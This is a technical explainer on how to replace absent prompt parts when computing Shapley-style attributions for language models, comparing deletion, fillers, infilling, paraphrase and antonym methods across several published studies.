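Replacing text with specified alternatives works best in a template, where each slot takes a known kind of value. Captum, an explanation library for PyTorch models, supports such templates. Its tutorial uses the text "Dave lives in Palm Coast, FL and is a lawyer. His personal interests include". The score is the log-probability Llama 2 assigns to the continuation "playing golf, hiking, and cooking."

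By default, Captum fills an absent slot with the empty string. It calls this a baseline, but the effect is to delete the text, and without "Dave" the first sentence has no subject. The tutorial therefore also replaces Dave with Sarah, Palm Coast with Seattle, FL with WA, lawyer with doctor, and "His" with "Her". Compared with Seattle, Palm Coast made golf more likely and hiking less likely. This comparison is easy to interpret, but it doesn't show what the model would predict if the city were unknown. As Mindful Modeler's *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs* points out, plausible replacements repair the sentence but also change the interpretation.

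Slots can also contradict one another. If each slot is a separate player, some coalitions put Palm Coast in Washington, and others give Sarah the pronoun "His". Captum lets the user group such slots into one player, which leaves three players in the example: name with pronoun, city with state, and occupation. Grouping avoids these contradictions, but the city and the state no longer get separate credits.

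### Averaging over several baselines

A single alternative, such as Seattle, has its own associations, which may affect the credit. A city in another state might make golf look less typical of Palm Coast. Averaging the credits over several alternatives, as the interventional value does, reduces the influence of any one of them.

Captum's tutorial lists four names with pronouns, two cities with states, and five occupations, which allows 40 complete baselines. The tutorial averages over three trials, but the default is one, so a user who supplies these lists and changes nothing else gets a noisier result.

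This case is small enough to avoid sampling. Each slot holds either its original value or one of its alternatives, so there are only 5 × 3 × 6 = 90 different prompts. Scoring each once and storing the results gives the exact average over all 40 baselines. Larger templates require sampling, and it helps to keep the same baseline for every coalition within a trial. Otherwise a player's marginal contribution also includes the effect of switching baselines.

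The list of alternatives is worth checking. One alternative in the tutorial pairs "Sarah" with a lower-case "her", although the pronoun begins a sentence. This formatting difference has nothing to do with Sarah. Its effect is probably small, but averaging only reduces it and doesn't remove it.

Averaging over baselines can also hide a strong effect. Suppose a flight costs $400, and its price raises the model's log-odds of choosing it by 1.2 compared with a price of $600 and lowers them by 1.2 compared with $200. The average credit is zero, even though price strongly affects the model's choice. It is safer to report the two contrasts separately and use the average only as a summary.

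Averaging attributions over underscores, ellipses and unknown tokens is harder to justify. These fillers all leave a visible gap, so averaging does not remove any missingness bias they share. If the attributions differ widely between fillers, that is still a useful warning that they depend on the choice of filler.

### Components that exclude one another

Lauziere, Daugherty and Kushner (2026), in *A Regression Framework for Understanding Prompt Component Impact on LLM Performance*, extended the use of stated alternatives. They divided a prompt into slots and listed the texts that could go into each. Each slot holds at most one text, and an empty slot is the baseline.

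Their test question was "3+2=". The first slot held one of seven texts, mostly instructions, or stayed empty. Each of ten further slots either held a solved sum or stayed empty. Five of the sums were right and five were wrong. They ran all 8 × 2¹⁰ = 8,192 possible prompts on Mistral-7B and GPT-OSS-20B. The score was the probability of "5" after the prompt divided by its probability after the question alone.

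One of the seven texts was a single underscore, which can be compared directly with leaving the same slot empty. On average, the underscore lowered GPT-OSS-20B's score by 0.231. That model gave "5" a probability of 0.22 after the question alone, so the drop is about five percentage points. For Mistral-7B the drop was 0.020, which is less than one percentage point and not statistically significant. Two fillers can be nearly interchangeable for one model and noticeably different for another, but a result from one slot and one sum is little evidence of how often this happens. In Mohammadi's flight questions, the choice of filler made only a modest difference to the combined share of prices and travel times.

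The choice of contrast mattered much more than the underscore did. Because the design includes every combination, subtracting one coefficient from another gives the average effect of swapping one text for the other. The table shows these differences for "Pretend you're a math expert."

| What the slot contains otherwise | Mistral-7B | GPT-OSS-20B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | +0.045 | −3.057 |
| An underscore | +0.065 | −2.826 |
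| "Ignore what I say next." | −0.024 | −0.128 |

The instruction seems to greatly harm GPT-OSS-20B's performance when compared with an empty slot, but it makes almost no difference when compared with the text that Lauziere and colleagues chose as its negative counterpart. The instruction and its counterpart both address the model conversationally just before a list of sums, so the harm may come more from the conversational style than from the mention of expertise. The effects for Mistral-7B are small, but their sign depends on which comparison is used.

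Mutually exclusive texts also change the Shapley calculation. No prompt contains all seven texts from the first slot, so v(all) doesn't exist and the credits can't add up to v(all) − v(none). Lauziere and colleagues instead average each text's marginal contributions over the prompts that could include it. For a text in the first slot, these are the 1,024 possible sets of solved sums. If each set size from 0 to 10 gets the same total weight, a set of s sums has weight

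1 / (11 · C(10, s))

where C(10, s) is the number of sets of that size. The published formula appears to have this part upside down, multiplying by the number of sets where an average has to divide by it.

They compared their regression with the adjusted Shapley values and found correlations of 0.969 and 0.997. A close match was likely, because both methods average the same score differences and differ only in the weights. Both also use an empty slot as the baseline, so the check doesn't show that this is the right baseline.

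### When everything has been replaced

Shapley credits are measured relative to the model's output on the prompt with every player absent. For a chat model, that prompt is seldom empty, because the software still adds markers that show who is speaking and often a system prompt. The model may respond to an empty message with a greeting or an offer to help, and to a row of underscores with a question about the blanks or an attempt to fill them in.

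The difference can be large when the score is a log-probability. Suppose a user asks "What is Australia's capital?", the four words are the players, and the score is the log-probability of "Canberra". If that answer has a probability of one in a billion after an empty message and one in a million after four underscores, v(none) is about 6.9 higher with the underscores. If no other score changed, each word's credit would be about 1.7 lower, which would change each word's share of the total.

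In multiple-choice questions, the fully replaced prompt can reveal a model's preference for a letter. Qin and colleagues treated the words of the question and the options as players and left the letters A to D in place. Their score is the log-odds of the correct answer. With all the words replaced, a model without a preference would give each letter a probability of 0.25, so v(none) would be −1.10. If the model instead gives B a probability of 0.40, v(none) is −0.41 when B is correct. The preference for B then leaves less credit to be divided among the words, although it has nothing to do with the question.

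Sometimes v(none) is an assumption. Wang and Jia's system samples k words for each vote, so it can't sample from a coalition with fewer than k words. In defining Shapley values for the system, they assign such coalitions a score of 1/C, where C is the number of labels. For a 20-word review with 80% of the words masked, k is 4. Adding a word to a coalition of zero, one or two others therefore leaves the score at 1/C, and those three sizes account for 3/20 of the weight in each word's Shapley value.

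v(none) is the score of the question alone, which is exactly 1 by Lauziere and colleagues' definition. They interpret the intercept of their regression as an estimate of v(none), but the intercept is 1.604 for Mistral-7B and 3.324 for GPT-OSS-20B. The regression is fitted to thousands of prompts, nearly all with several components, and extrapolates badly to the one with none. There is no reason to estimate v(none) this way, since it can be measured directly in one run.

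Keeping the user's question in place is a good way to make v(none) meaningful. Captum's tutorial does this in a task where the model classifies a film review after seeing four labelled examples. Only the examples are players. If none remain, the line that introduces them is also removed, leaving an ordinary request to classify the review. The first example to enter a coalition therefore brings the introductory line with it. If that line has the same effect whichever examples follow it, the Shapley formula divides the effect equally among the four.

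## Filling the gap with text sampled from a language model

With infilling, a second language model writes new text in place of each absent player, so the model being explained receives an ordinary sentence with no gaps or broken grammar. But the credit also depends on what the second model writes.

### The algorithm

To estimate v(S) by infilling:

1. Keep the players in S word for word, and mark a gap where each absent player stood.
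2. Have a language model, the infiller, write text for all the gaps together. Repeat this m times with random sampling.
3. Score each of the m completed prompts with the model under explanation.
4. Average the m scores.

The rest of the Shapley calculation stays the same. The full prompt needs only one score because it has no gaps. The infiller should fill the gaps together because their contents may depend on one another. If it fills them separately, it may write "Paris" in one and "Germany" in the next.

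The table adds infilling to the film review, again with invented scores.

| Operator | v(both) | v("not") | v("good") | v(none) | Credit for "not" | Credit for "good" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deletion | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.475 | −0.075 |
| Sampled infill | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.45 | 0.60 | −0.15 |

The largest change is in the prompt that keeps only "not". Deletion leaves "The film was not", a fragment with little information about the review. An infiller would complete it with something like "good", "great" or "worth the money", and most of the resulting reviews would be negative. The score therefore rises from 0.60 to 0.85, which moves 0.125 of credit from "good" to "not".

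### When the average equals the observational value

Infilling estimates the observational value if the infiller draws at random from the distribution of the missing text given the kept words.

One random infill per coalition gives a noisy but unbiased estimate. In the earlier example, where one infill in ten restores "not", the true value is 0.135, but a single draw gives either 0.90 or 0.05. Over many orders, these errors average out if the program draws a new infill each time it meets the coalition, but not if it reuses a stored one. An infiller that always writes its most probable text would give 0.05 every time, so repetition would not correct the error.

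The infills also depend on the infiller's training data. BERT was trained on Wikipedia and books, so its predictions may not suit a customer's complaint or a system prompt. It also fills each mask with exactly one token, whereas a chat model can write any number of words. If the infiller can leave a gap empty, deletion becomes one of the possible infills.

Instructions to the infilling model change the distribution further. "Write something neutral" and "do not use the original word" both exclude text that could naturally fill the gap. Averaging over the samples then estimates a different value function, which may be useful but needs its own description.

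### Words that the rest of the prompt gives away

The main weakness of infilling is this restoration of removed words. If the infiller restores a word with probability q, and its other infills lower the score by d on average, the average fall in the score is

(1 − q) · d

If d is 0.60 and q is 0.9, the fall is only 0.06, so a decisive word gets little credit if it is easy to guess.

For example, a system prompt might contain the instruction "Answer in French" followed by two sample answers in French that are never replaced. An infiller conditioned on the samples will nearly always generate another instruction to use French, such as "Reply in French". Because this replacement has the same effect, the original instruction gets almost no credit, even if the model would answer in English with the samples alone.

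*Double Trouble* (Pham, Bui and colleagues, 2021) measured how often BERT restores a single missing word. BERT's top prediction was the original word for 49% of the words in film reviews, 59% in pairs of short sentences and 65% in reading passages of about 300 tokens. Its correct predictions had an average probability above 0.8. Longer texts provide more context, so the problem of restored words may well be worse for long prompts. A stronger infiller would also restore more words.

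Forbidding the original word can bring back the unnatural text that infilling was meant to avoid, as Pham and colleagues point out. In "A group of people prepare hot air balloons for takeoff", BERT gave "hot" a probability of 0.9997 and the next most likely word, "compressed", 0.0001. If "hot" is forbidden, every infill has to come from the remaining 0.0003 of the probability.

Shapley values soften the effect when the words that imply each other are all players. "Hot" and "air" then share the credit, as redundant pairs do, whereas leave-one-out gives each of them almost nothing. Shapley values don't soften the effect for the French instruction, because the samples are present in every coalition, including the one with no players, so the effect of the restored instruction is already part of v(none).

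The observational formula gives a player credit for information that the kept text lacks, so a predictable word gets low credit even when the sampling is accurate. The French instruction adds hardly any such information, so its credit is low. A developer who reads that credit as a prediction of what would happen without the instruction will be misled.

### Input marginalization

Kim, Yi and colleagues (2020), in *Interpretation of NLP models through input marginalization*, used BERT to infill one word at a time. Write x for the text, x₋ᵢ for the text without word i, and y for the predicted label. With odds(p) = p/(1 − p), the credit of word i is

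log₂ odds( p(y | x) ) − log₂ odds( Σ_w p(w | x₋ᵢ) · p(y | x₋ᵢ, w) )

The sum runs over the words w in BERT's vocabulary. Kim and colleagues skipped words with a probability below 10⁻⁵ to save time. The method is leave-one-out with infilling, not a Shapley value.

In their example, a classifier gave the sentence "It's also, clearly, great fun" a score of 0.979. Replacing the second comma with a padding token lowered the score to 0.890, which makes the comma look important. Replacing it with "a", a word sampled from BERT, lowered the score only to 0.977.

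The test of input marginalization used 700 sentences from SST-2, a collection of film reviews labelled positive or negative. It replaced the highest-ranked words with words sampled from BERT until 20% of the words had been replaced, and measured the area under the curve of the classifier's confidence, which is lower when confidence falls faster. The area was 0.497 for input marginalization, 0.517 for the unknown token and 0.528 for padding.

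Words that annotators tagged as neutral also got less credit, 0.053 on average compared with 0.175 with padding. This is weak evidence, because many neutral words, such as "the", are easy to guess, so their credit would be small whatever the classifier did with them.

### The test that found against it

Pham and colleagues suspected that the confidence test favoured input marginalization because the test and the method both used BERT to replace words. They reproduced the result and added a comparison with leave-one-out by plain deletion, which Kim and colleagues had not included. They also ran a version of the test that deleted words instead of replacing them using BERT. The table gives the areas for two datasets, where lower is better. The task in e-SNLI is to decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither.

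| Dataset | How the test removes words | Input marginalization | Deletion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 | BERT replaces them | 0.492 | 0.507 |
| SST-2 | Deletes them | 0.473 | 0.424 |
| e-SNLI | BERT replaces them | 0.282 | 0.333 |
| e-SNLI | Deletes them | 0.391 | 0.251 |

Each method scores best when the test removes words the same way the method does. The original result therefore doesn't show that input marginalization is better at finding the important words.

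They next removed the top-ranked 10%, 20% or 30% of words from the SST-2 training and test texts and trained five new classifiers each time. A better ranking should leave less for the new classifiers to learn from. With 10% of the words deleted, accuracy fell from 92.6% to 74.6% under the deletion ranking and to 76.2% under input marginalization. This difference was significant (p = 0.037), but those in the other five comparisons were not. One significant result in six could easily be chance, so the two methods effectively tied.

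They also compared the credits with words that people had highlighted, which measures plausibility, not faithfulness. On a scale from 0 to 1, agreement on film reviews was 0.52 for input marginalization and 0.53 for deletion. On the long reading passages, it was 0.09 for input marginalization and 0.23 for deletion. This pattern fits the restoration problem, since BERT restored the most words on those passages.

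Another check replaced the classifier's last layer with random weights, which should greatly change any credits that describe the classifier. In SST-2, the credit changed sign for 71% of words under deletion, but for only 62% under input marginalization. The credits for "hot", "air" and "balloons" stayed near zero through three random replacements of the layer.

Pham and colleagues argue that if BERT gives the original word a probability of 0.81, the word's credit can't exceed 0.19. This holds for differences in probability, but input marginalization uses log-odds. If the classifier's confidence is 0.999, such a word can still get a credit of up to 7.9. For "hot", with a probability of 0.9997, the limit is about 0.4. The log-odds scale therefore allows large credit for some moderately predictable words, though not for the most predictable ones.

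### Many gaps at once

A Shapley calculation seldom removes just one word. On average, its coalitions lack half of the players, and there infilling has a better record.

Pham and colleagues found that deleting one word lowered the accuracy of three classifiers by 1 to 5 points, while deleting about half of the words, as LIME does, lowered it by 16 to 26 points. They therefore modified LIME to fill each gap with BERT's most probable word, and repeated the retraining test on SST-2. Accuracy after removal was lower with infilling in all nine comparisons. With 30% of the words removed, accuracy was 70.8% with infilling and 77.5% with ordinary LIME.

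The test deleted words, which should have favoured ordinary LIME, so a match between method and test can't explain this result. It is the best evidence here for using infilling in Shapley calculations. However, the experiment filled each gap with BERT's most probable word rather than a random draw, so it supports using fluent replacement text but not specifically the observational value. Agreement with human highlights fell slightly, from 0.568 to 0.557.

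### Infilling for models that generate text

The classifiers above choose among a few labels. Zhao and Shan (2024), in *ReAGent*, used infilling to explain which parts of a prompt lead a language model to its next token. Their method works in a loop:

1. Pick a random 30% of the prompt's tokens and replace them with tokens that RoBERTa predicts.
2. Measure how far the probability of the original next token falls.
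3. If it falls, raise the importance of the replaced tokens and lower that of the rest. If it rises, do the opposite.
4. Stop when the model still ranks the original next token among its top three after RoBERTa has replaced the 70% of tokens with the least importance.

The final importances are positive and sum to 1, so they can't show that a word worked against the output, as "good" does in the film review.

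Zhao and Shan tested six models with between 350 million and 6.7 billion parameters. Their method scored highest in 17 of 18 averages over tasks and models. But when they compared replacement operators, random tokens from the vocabulary did better than RoBERTa's predictions for all six models on one of the two faithfulness measures, and for four of the six on the other. Random tokens needed far more steps, however, averaging 3,126 to 4,878 compared with 108 to 364 for RoBERTa's predictions.

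The clear advantage of infilling in these results is speed. Random replacement may have benefited from its extra steps, which could have averaged out more noise. The measures also blank out parts of the token vectors, which creates unnatural inputs and may favor a method that does the same.

RoBERTa's idea of plausible text can differ from that of the model under explanation. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* avoids this difference by using the explained model as its own infiller. A generative model predicts only forwards, while an infill also has to suit the text after the gap. Bayes' rule combines the two requirements:

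P(w | before, after) ∝ P(w | before) · P(after | before, w)

The model supplies both factors. The method computes them for every token w in the vocabulary and uses them to average the probability of the response. For one missing token, this average is exact under the model's own distribution, with no sampling error. The credit then reflects this model's predictions about text, including its mistakes, rather than those of a separate infiller.

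Restoration still occurs. Across seven prompts and eight models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, the rest of the prompt implied most of the tokens that scored near zero.

In one case, a negative score helped improve a prompt. The prompt labelled a text about the Cassini space probe "Passage", and a small Llama model gave a rambling answer that called the text a sentence. The second part of "Passage" got a negative score because the model favoured a token that suggested "Sentence". Changing the label to "Sentence" produced a more coherent answer. Deleting tokens instead could have shown that the label was harmful, but would not have suggested a replacement.

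### LIME-LLM

*LIME-LLM* (Mihaila, Sharma et al., 2026) fills the gaps with a much stronger model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, to explain BERT-base classifiers. Like LIME, it fits a linear model that predicts the classifier's score from which words remain, and uses each word's weight as its credit. Altered texts that resemble the original count for more in the fit.

These weights are not Shapley values, because the fit doesn't weight coalitions as the Shapley formula does and the resulting weights need not satisfy efficiency. But the same method of filling gaps could be used equally well in a Shapley calculation.

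For each text, the infiller writes 20 altered versions. Each version has its own mask, which the infiller fills once, changing only the masked words. Half of the versions use a "neutral" infill, which should preserve the classifier's label, and half use a "boundary" infill, which should push the classifier towards another label. The masking favours words that already seem important, and the instructions for boundary infills forbid synonyms of those words.

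The test used 50 texts from each of three datasets: SST-2, HateXplain (hateful and offensive posts) and CoLA (ungrammatical sentences). The classifiers had labelled all 150 correctly. Mihaila and colleagues compared the credits with words that people had highlighted as reasons for the label. They used two measures:

- ROC is the chance that a random highlighted word ranks above a random word that nobody highlighted. A random ranking scores 0.5.
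- PR summarises how many of the top-ranked words are highlighted ones. Its chance level depends on the share of words highlighted.

Partition SHAP is a version of SHAP that groups neighbouring words. Integrated Gradients adds up a model's gradients between a baseline and the input, so it needs access to the model's internals. LLiMe has a language model paraphrase the text.

| Method | SST-2 ROC | SST-2 PR | HateXplain ROC | HateXplain PR | CoLA ROC | CoLA PR |
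|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LIME | 0.510 | 0.366 | 0.336 | 0.234 | 0.255 | 0.210 |
| Partition SHAP | 0.529 | 0.455 | 0.521 | 0.415 | 0.544 | 0.393 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.665 | 0.483 | 0.579 | 0.491 | 0.540 | 0.402 |
| LLiMe | 0.439 | 0.299 | 0.480 | 0.312 | 0.391 | 0.261 |
| LIME-LLM | 0.681 | 0.425 | 0.627 | 0.485 | 0.598 | 0.457 |

LIME-LLM has the highest ROC on all three datasets, but Integrated Gradients has a higher PR than LIME-LLM on two of them, and Partition SHAP does on one. The paper gives confidence intervals only for LIME, and they cover variation across its random seeds, not the choice of texts. With only 50 texts per dataset, a lead of 0.016 over Integrated Gradients on SST-2 is weak evidence that LIME-LLM is better.

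LIME scores 0.255 on CoLA, where a method without any signal should score about 0.5 by chance. Mihaila and colleagues say that LIME fails there because broken text provides no signal, but that doesn't explain a score so far below chance. LIME ranked highlighted words below the others about three times in four, so reversing its ranking would give about 0.745, well above LIME-LLM's 0.598. On HateXplain, the reversed ranking would score 0.664, again above LIME-LLM. Partition SHAP also removes words, but its scores stay above 0.5 throughout.

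A reversed sign would explain the pattern. LIME's software explains class 1 unless the user chooses another. In the usual numbering, class 1 means "acceptable" in CoLA and "normal" in HateXplain, and the test included no texts with those labels. In SST-2, class 1 is "positive", so the sign would be wrong for the negative half of the texts and the average would be near 0.5, as observed. This is a conjecture, since Mihaila and colleagues mention default settings but don't state which class they explained. Until someone checks, the reported gains of 34% to 135% over LIME are weak evidence about infilling.

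LLiMe scores below 0.5 on all three datasets. It also failed to explain 86% of the HateXplain texts, probably because safety filters blocked the paraphrases, so its score on that dataset may be based on about seven texts.

Suppose someone used the same two kinds of infill to compute Shapley values for the film review, and the infiller always reached its target label. Neutral infills would score 0.90 and boundary infills 0.05, so every incomplete prompt would average 0.475. "Not" and "good" would then each get a credit of 0.2125. With any number of players, such an infiller makes all the credits equal.

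LIME-LLM's linear model could still find differences in that situation, but only by learning which words the boundary masks covered more often than the neutral masks did. Those are likely to be the words that seemed important beforehand, so the method's results would partly repeat that initial judgment.

In *A Comparative Analysis of Counterfactual Explanation Methods for Text Classifiers*, McAleese and Keane (2024) found that language models wrote natural alternatives that often failed to change a BERT classifier's output. Such failures carry information about the classifier, but they also depend on the language model's skill at infilling, and Shapley credits don't separate the classifier's effect from the infiller's.

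LIME-LLM's credits could match human highlights even if they don't describe the classifier. Its infiller, Claude, has already learned a lot about which words express a sentiment or break a rule of grammar. When Mihaila and colleagues asked an earlier Claude model to highlight such words in SST-2 sentences without using the BERT classifier, its agreement with people reached 0.69 on a scale from 0 to 1. A good control would be to run LIME-LLM on a classifier with random weights, where credits that describe the classifier should no longer match human highlights.

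The highlights may not be independent of language models either. According to the main text, two people labelled the SST-2 and CoLA texts independently, but according to the appendix, they checked highlights that a language model had written.

Changing the infiller also changed the results for the same classifiers. With GPT-4.1, ROC fell to 0.578 on SST-2 and 0.550 on HateXplain. With Gemini 3 Flash, it was 0.682 and 0.659 on those datasets, but only 0.544 on CoLA. Some of these differences are larger than LIME-LLM's lead over Integrated Gradients.

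A Shapley calculation can safely borrow only LIME-LLM's rule of keeping unmasked words verbatim and writing one new infill for each mask. Without the instructions about labels, this procedure is the algorithm above with m = 1.

### What infilling costs

The table shows the approximate work needed to explain one text of 20 words, if each word is one token.

| Method | Work |
|---|---|
| Input marginalization, BERT's whole vocabulary | 610,000 classifier runs |
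| Input marginalization, ten likeliest words per gap | 200 classifier runs |
| ReAGent | Three runs of 108 to 364 steps on average, for each output token |
| Probabilistic attribution, vocabulary of 100,000 | 2 million model runs |
| LIME-LLM | One request to the infiller and 20 classifier runs |
| Shapley values, 200 orders with ten infills per coalition | 38,000 infills and as many model runs |

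Pham and colleagues used only the ten most likely words, which accounted for 81% to 92% of BERT's probability, and reached the same conclusions as with the longer list. A similar cut would let probabilistic attribution run with much less computation, and the paper proposes this as future work.

LIME-LLM explained all 150 texts in 58 minutes with Claude Sonnet 4.5, 53 minutes with GPT-4.1 and two and a half hours with Gemini 3 Flash. LLiMe needed 3,550 requests and 11 hours. The Claude version of LIME-LLM wrote 20 infills in about 23 seconds. At that speed, the 38,000 infills for a single Shapley calculation would take 12 hours. Sending requests in parallel would shorten the wait but not reduce the number of infills.

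Using fewer and larger players helps more. Five paragraphs have only 31 incomplete coalitions, so ten infills for each make 310, which take about six minutes at the same speed if the paragraphs are short. An infiller is also less likely to guess a whole paragraph than a single word. One can check this by reading a sample of infills and counting how many restore the missing content. If few do, restoration is unlikely to be why a player's credit is low.

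## Replacing text with a paraphrase

People use "paraphrase" for three operations. The first rewords a player but keeps its meaning, as when "not good" becomes "hardly good". In the second, a language model rewrites the whole prompt to remove one player's content and express the rest in new words. The third changes a player's meaning but keeps the sentence fluent, for example by turning "good" into "bad". All three produce readable text, without the fragments left by deletion or the visible gaps left by a filler. But the resulting credits measure different things, and rewording a player doesn't measure the contribution of its content, because that content stays in the prompt.

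### Rewording a player and keeping its meaning

Suppose that "hardly" stands in for an absent "not" in the film review, and "great" for an absent "good". The scores are again invented.

| Players kept | Prompt after rewording | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | The film was not good | 0.90 |
| "not" | The film was not great | 0.85 |
| "good" | The film was hardly good | 0.88 |
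| none | The film was hardly great | 0.84 |

The credits are:

φ(not) = (0.01 + 0.02) / 2 = 0.015

φ(good) = (0.04 + 0.05) / 2 = 0.045

"Not" decides the label, since the review is positive without it, and deletion gave it a credit of 0.475. With paraphrase replacement, it gets almost no credit, and only a third as much as "good". The arithmetic is right, but all four prompts are negative reviews, so the scores can only measure the effect of writing "not" instead of "hardly".

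Paraphrasing is an extreme case of the restoration problem with infilling, because a good paraphrase always restores the removed content, while an infiller does so only sometimes. If a model responded only to meaning, replacing text with paraphrases would result in zero credit for every player in every prompt.

The original wording also has a built-in advantage with one common score. Suppose the score is the log-probability of a response that the model sampled from the original prompt. Let P be the model's distribution over responses to that prompt and Q its distribution after every player has been reworded. Averaged over sampled responses, the total credit is

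E[ v(all) − v(none) ] = KL(P‖Q)

which is never negative. Rewording therefore seems to do harm on average, even if the reworded prompt produces equally good answers.

### Rewriting the whole prompt

LIME fits its linear model to altered texts that contain only words from the original. These texts often make little sense, and they may all receive the same label, which leaves the linear model with little to explain. To avoid these problems, *LLiMe* (Angiulli, De Luca and colleagues, 2025) has a language model write the altered texts. They can use new words, and the procedure makes sure that they cover every class. LLiMe also returns the edits that would most influence the classifier's decision.

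Those edits are useful for finding out how the label could change, but they are harder to use for dividing credit among the original words. Suppose a rewrite of "The film was not good" reads "I loved every minute of this picture", and the probability of "negative" falls from 0.90 to 0.02. The rewrite dropped "not" and "good", replaced "film", switched to the first person and made the tone enthusiastic. The fall of 0.88 results from all these changes together.

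More rewrites help only if the changes vary independently. If every rewrite that drops "not" also becomes enthusiastic, a linear model fits equally well whether it assigns all of the 0.88 to the word, all of it to the tone, or half to each. Mihaila and colleagues raise this objection to LLiMe, noting that free paraphrasing can change syntax, vocabulary and tone at once. They were promoting their own method, which scored higher, but the objection follows from the algebra rather than from those scores.

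Rewriting the whole prompt breaks the definition of a coalition used for Shapley values, because it changes the kept players as well as the absent ones. Suppose a prompt has two sentences, A and B, that have no effect on the score. The original scores 0.50, the rewrite that keeps A scores 0.56, the one that keeps B scores 0.47, and the one that keeps neither scores 0.52. A then gets a credit of 0.035 and B gets −0.055, solely because of differences in phrasing between the rewrites and the original.

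Averaging over many rewrites of each coalition reduces the effect of accidental changes, but it doesn't remove changes that the language model makes every time, such as polishing the style. Only the original prompt is unpolished, so if polish raises the score of every rewritten prompt equally, it lowers every player's credit, as a uniform missingness bias does. Rewriting the full prompt as well, with nothing left out, avoids this, but then v(all) is no longer the score of the prompt that the user sent.

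### Changing the meaning of one player

If the goal is to measure what a player's content contributes, the replacement has to change that content and leave the other players unchanged. ConceptX, from *Concept-Level Explainability for Auditing & Steering LLM Responses* (Amara, Sevastjanova and El-Assady, 2025), does this word by word. Its players are content words with many links in ConceptNet, a large database of relations between concepts, so function words such as "the" and "of" stay in every prompt. ConceptX deletes an absent player, replaces it with a neutral word chosen by GPT-4o mini, or replaces it with an antonym from ConceptNet. If ConceptNet has no antonym, ConceptX uses a random word.

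ConceptX scores the model's new response by the cosine similarity between its embedding and that of a target, which can be the original response, a reference text, or an aspect such as "woman" or "harmful". A concept's credit is the average score when the concept is present minus the average score when it is absent. TokenSHAP computes credits for tokens the same way, so neither method's credits are Shapley values.

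Neutral words were hard to find. The instructions to GPT-4o mini forbid synonyms and words close in meaning, but the published examples include both.

| Original word | "Neutral" replacement | Antonym replacement |
|---|---|---|
| suicidal | creative | hopeful |
| dumb | silly | smart |
| story | narrative | truth |
| hide | display | reveal |
| uninhibited | restricted | restricted |

"Creative" is a plausible neutral replacement. "Silly" and "narrative" are rewordings, so they would hide the contribution of "dumb" and "story". "Display" is close to the opposite of "hide", and the neutral word for "uninhibited" is also its antonym. A single set of credits can therefore mix the effects of rewording, removing and reversing content. Mihaila and colleagues describe a related failure, in which a language model that should turn "terrible" into "great" writes "poor" instead.

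Antonyms are easier to check, but several at once can restore the original meaning. In the film review, let "really" stand in for "not" and "bad" for "good", with these invented scores:

| Players kept | Prompt after reversal | Probability of "negative" |
|---|---|---|
| "not" and "good" | The film was not good | 0.90 |
| "not" | The film was not bad | 0.30 |
| "good" | The film was really good | 0.03 |
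| none | The film was really bad | 0.97 |

"Not" gets 0.10 and "good" gets −0.17. Reversing either word alone changes the verdict, but reversing both restores it, so the total credit is only −0.07. Opposites suit a comparison of two complete alternatives for one player, but they can mislead in a sum over coalitions where many players are reversed at once.

### What ConceptX found

One test used 240 instructions that began or ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and were meant to trigger stereotypes. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases for all three models tested, while TokenSHAP did so in fewer than a tenth. Part of this gap comes from the number of players. "You are a woman. Describe an ideal CEO" has eight words but only four content words. A random ranking of the four content words puts "woman" in the top two half of the time, while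 a random ranking of all eight words does so a quarter of the time.

ConceptX ranked the gender word first nearly twice as often when the target was the word "woman" or "man" instead of the original response. This helps find what makes a response resemble the target, but a response can be close to "woman" because it mentions women, without containing any stereotype.

Amara and colleagues also deleted the top-ranked word from film reviews and measured how much a separate sentiment classifier's prediction changed. A larger change counts as better. Deleting a random word changed the prediction by about 0.13.

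| Model explained | TokenSHAP | ConceptX, deletion | ConceptX, neutral | ConceptX, antonym |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 0.333 | 0.281 | 0.252 | 0.297 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.236 | 0.247 | 0.253 | 0.232 |
| LLaMA-3-3B | 0.128 | 0.180 | 0.172 | 0.174 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.348 | 0.291 | 0.259 | 0.246 |

The three ConceptX columns can be compared directly because they differ only in the replacement operator. Neutral words did better than deletion for one of the four models, by 0.006, which is less than the variation between random samples of reviews. In a test of harmful requests to Mistral-7B, 46.3% of answers were unsafe. Deleting the word ConceptX ranked highest reduced this to 24.2% when the ranking used deletion and 28.1% when it used neutral words. These results give no sign that fluent text identifies more influential words, though it may be useful for other reasons.

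The sentiment test has a weakness as a test of attribution, because the classifier that judged the deletions wasn't the model being explained. GPT-4o mini did best, with changes above 0.40, when it just named the word most responsible for the sentiment. A method can therefore score well by picking out words that sound emotional, regardless of how the explained model used them.

TokenSHAP performed best for Gemma and GPT-4o mini, which Amara and colleagues attribute to function words such as "not", "no" and "without". They acknowledge that ConceptX may miss negation. In "The film was not good", ConceptX would keep "not" in every prompt and assign it no attribution, whichever replacement operator it used.

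### Comparing an edit with a harmless one

Even a careful change to a text's meaning also changes its wording. An editor who swaps a patient's gender in a medical question changes pronouns, nouns and perhaps a name, and a model may react to any change in those words. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, call such an edit a compound treatment because it combines the variable of interest with a particular way of expressing it. They propose measuring the effect of a harmless edit of the same size and counting only the amount by which the original edit's effect exceeds it.

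For each prompt pᵢ they make a targeted version pᵢ′, such as one with the gender swapped, and a benign version pᵢ″ that should not affect the answer. If d is a measure of how far the model's output moved, the excess is

Δᵢ = d(pᵢ, pᵢ′) − d(pᵢ, pᵢ″)

and the test asks whether its average is above zero.

The main benign edit is a paraphrase by GPT-5.2 that changes about the same share of tokens as the targeted edit. When paraphrases changed 60% of the tokens instead of 5%, the share of answers that flipped rose from 6% to 14% on one medical question and from 5% to 13% on another. A second benign edit adds an irrelevant sentence before the prompt, such as "A family member came with me to the appointment."

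The simplest choice for d is whether the answer flips. Yang and colleagues also use two measures of association between paired answers, and two that compare the full probabilities of the answers: the KL divergence and the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M), with M = (P + Q)/2

It runs from 0 for identical distributions to 1 for distributions with no overlap. Both divergences reflect a fall in the probability of "yes" from 0.95 to 0.85, which leaves the flip rate unchanged. In simulations, they detected effects far more often than the other measures.

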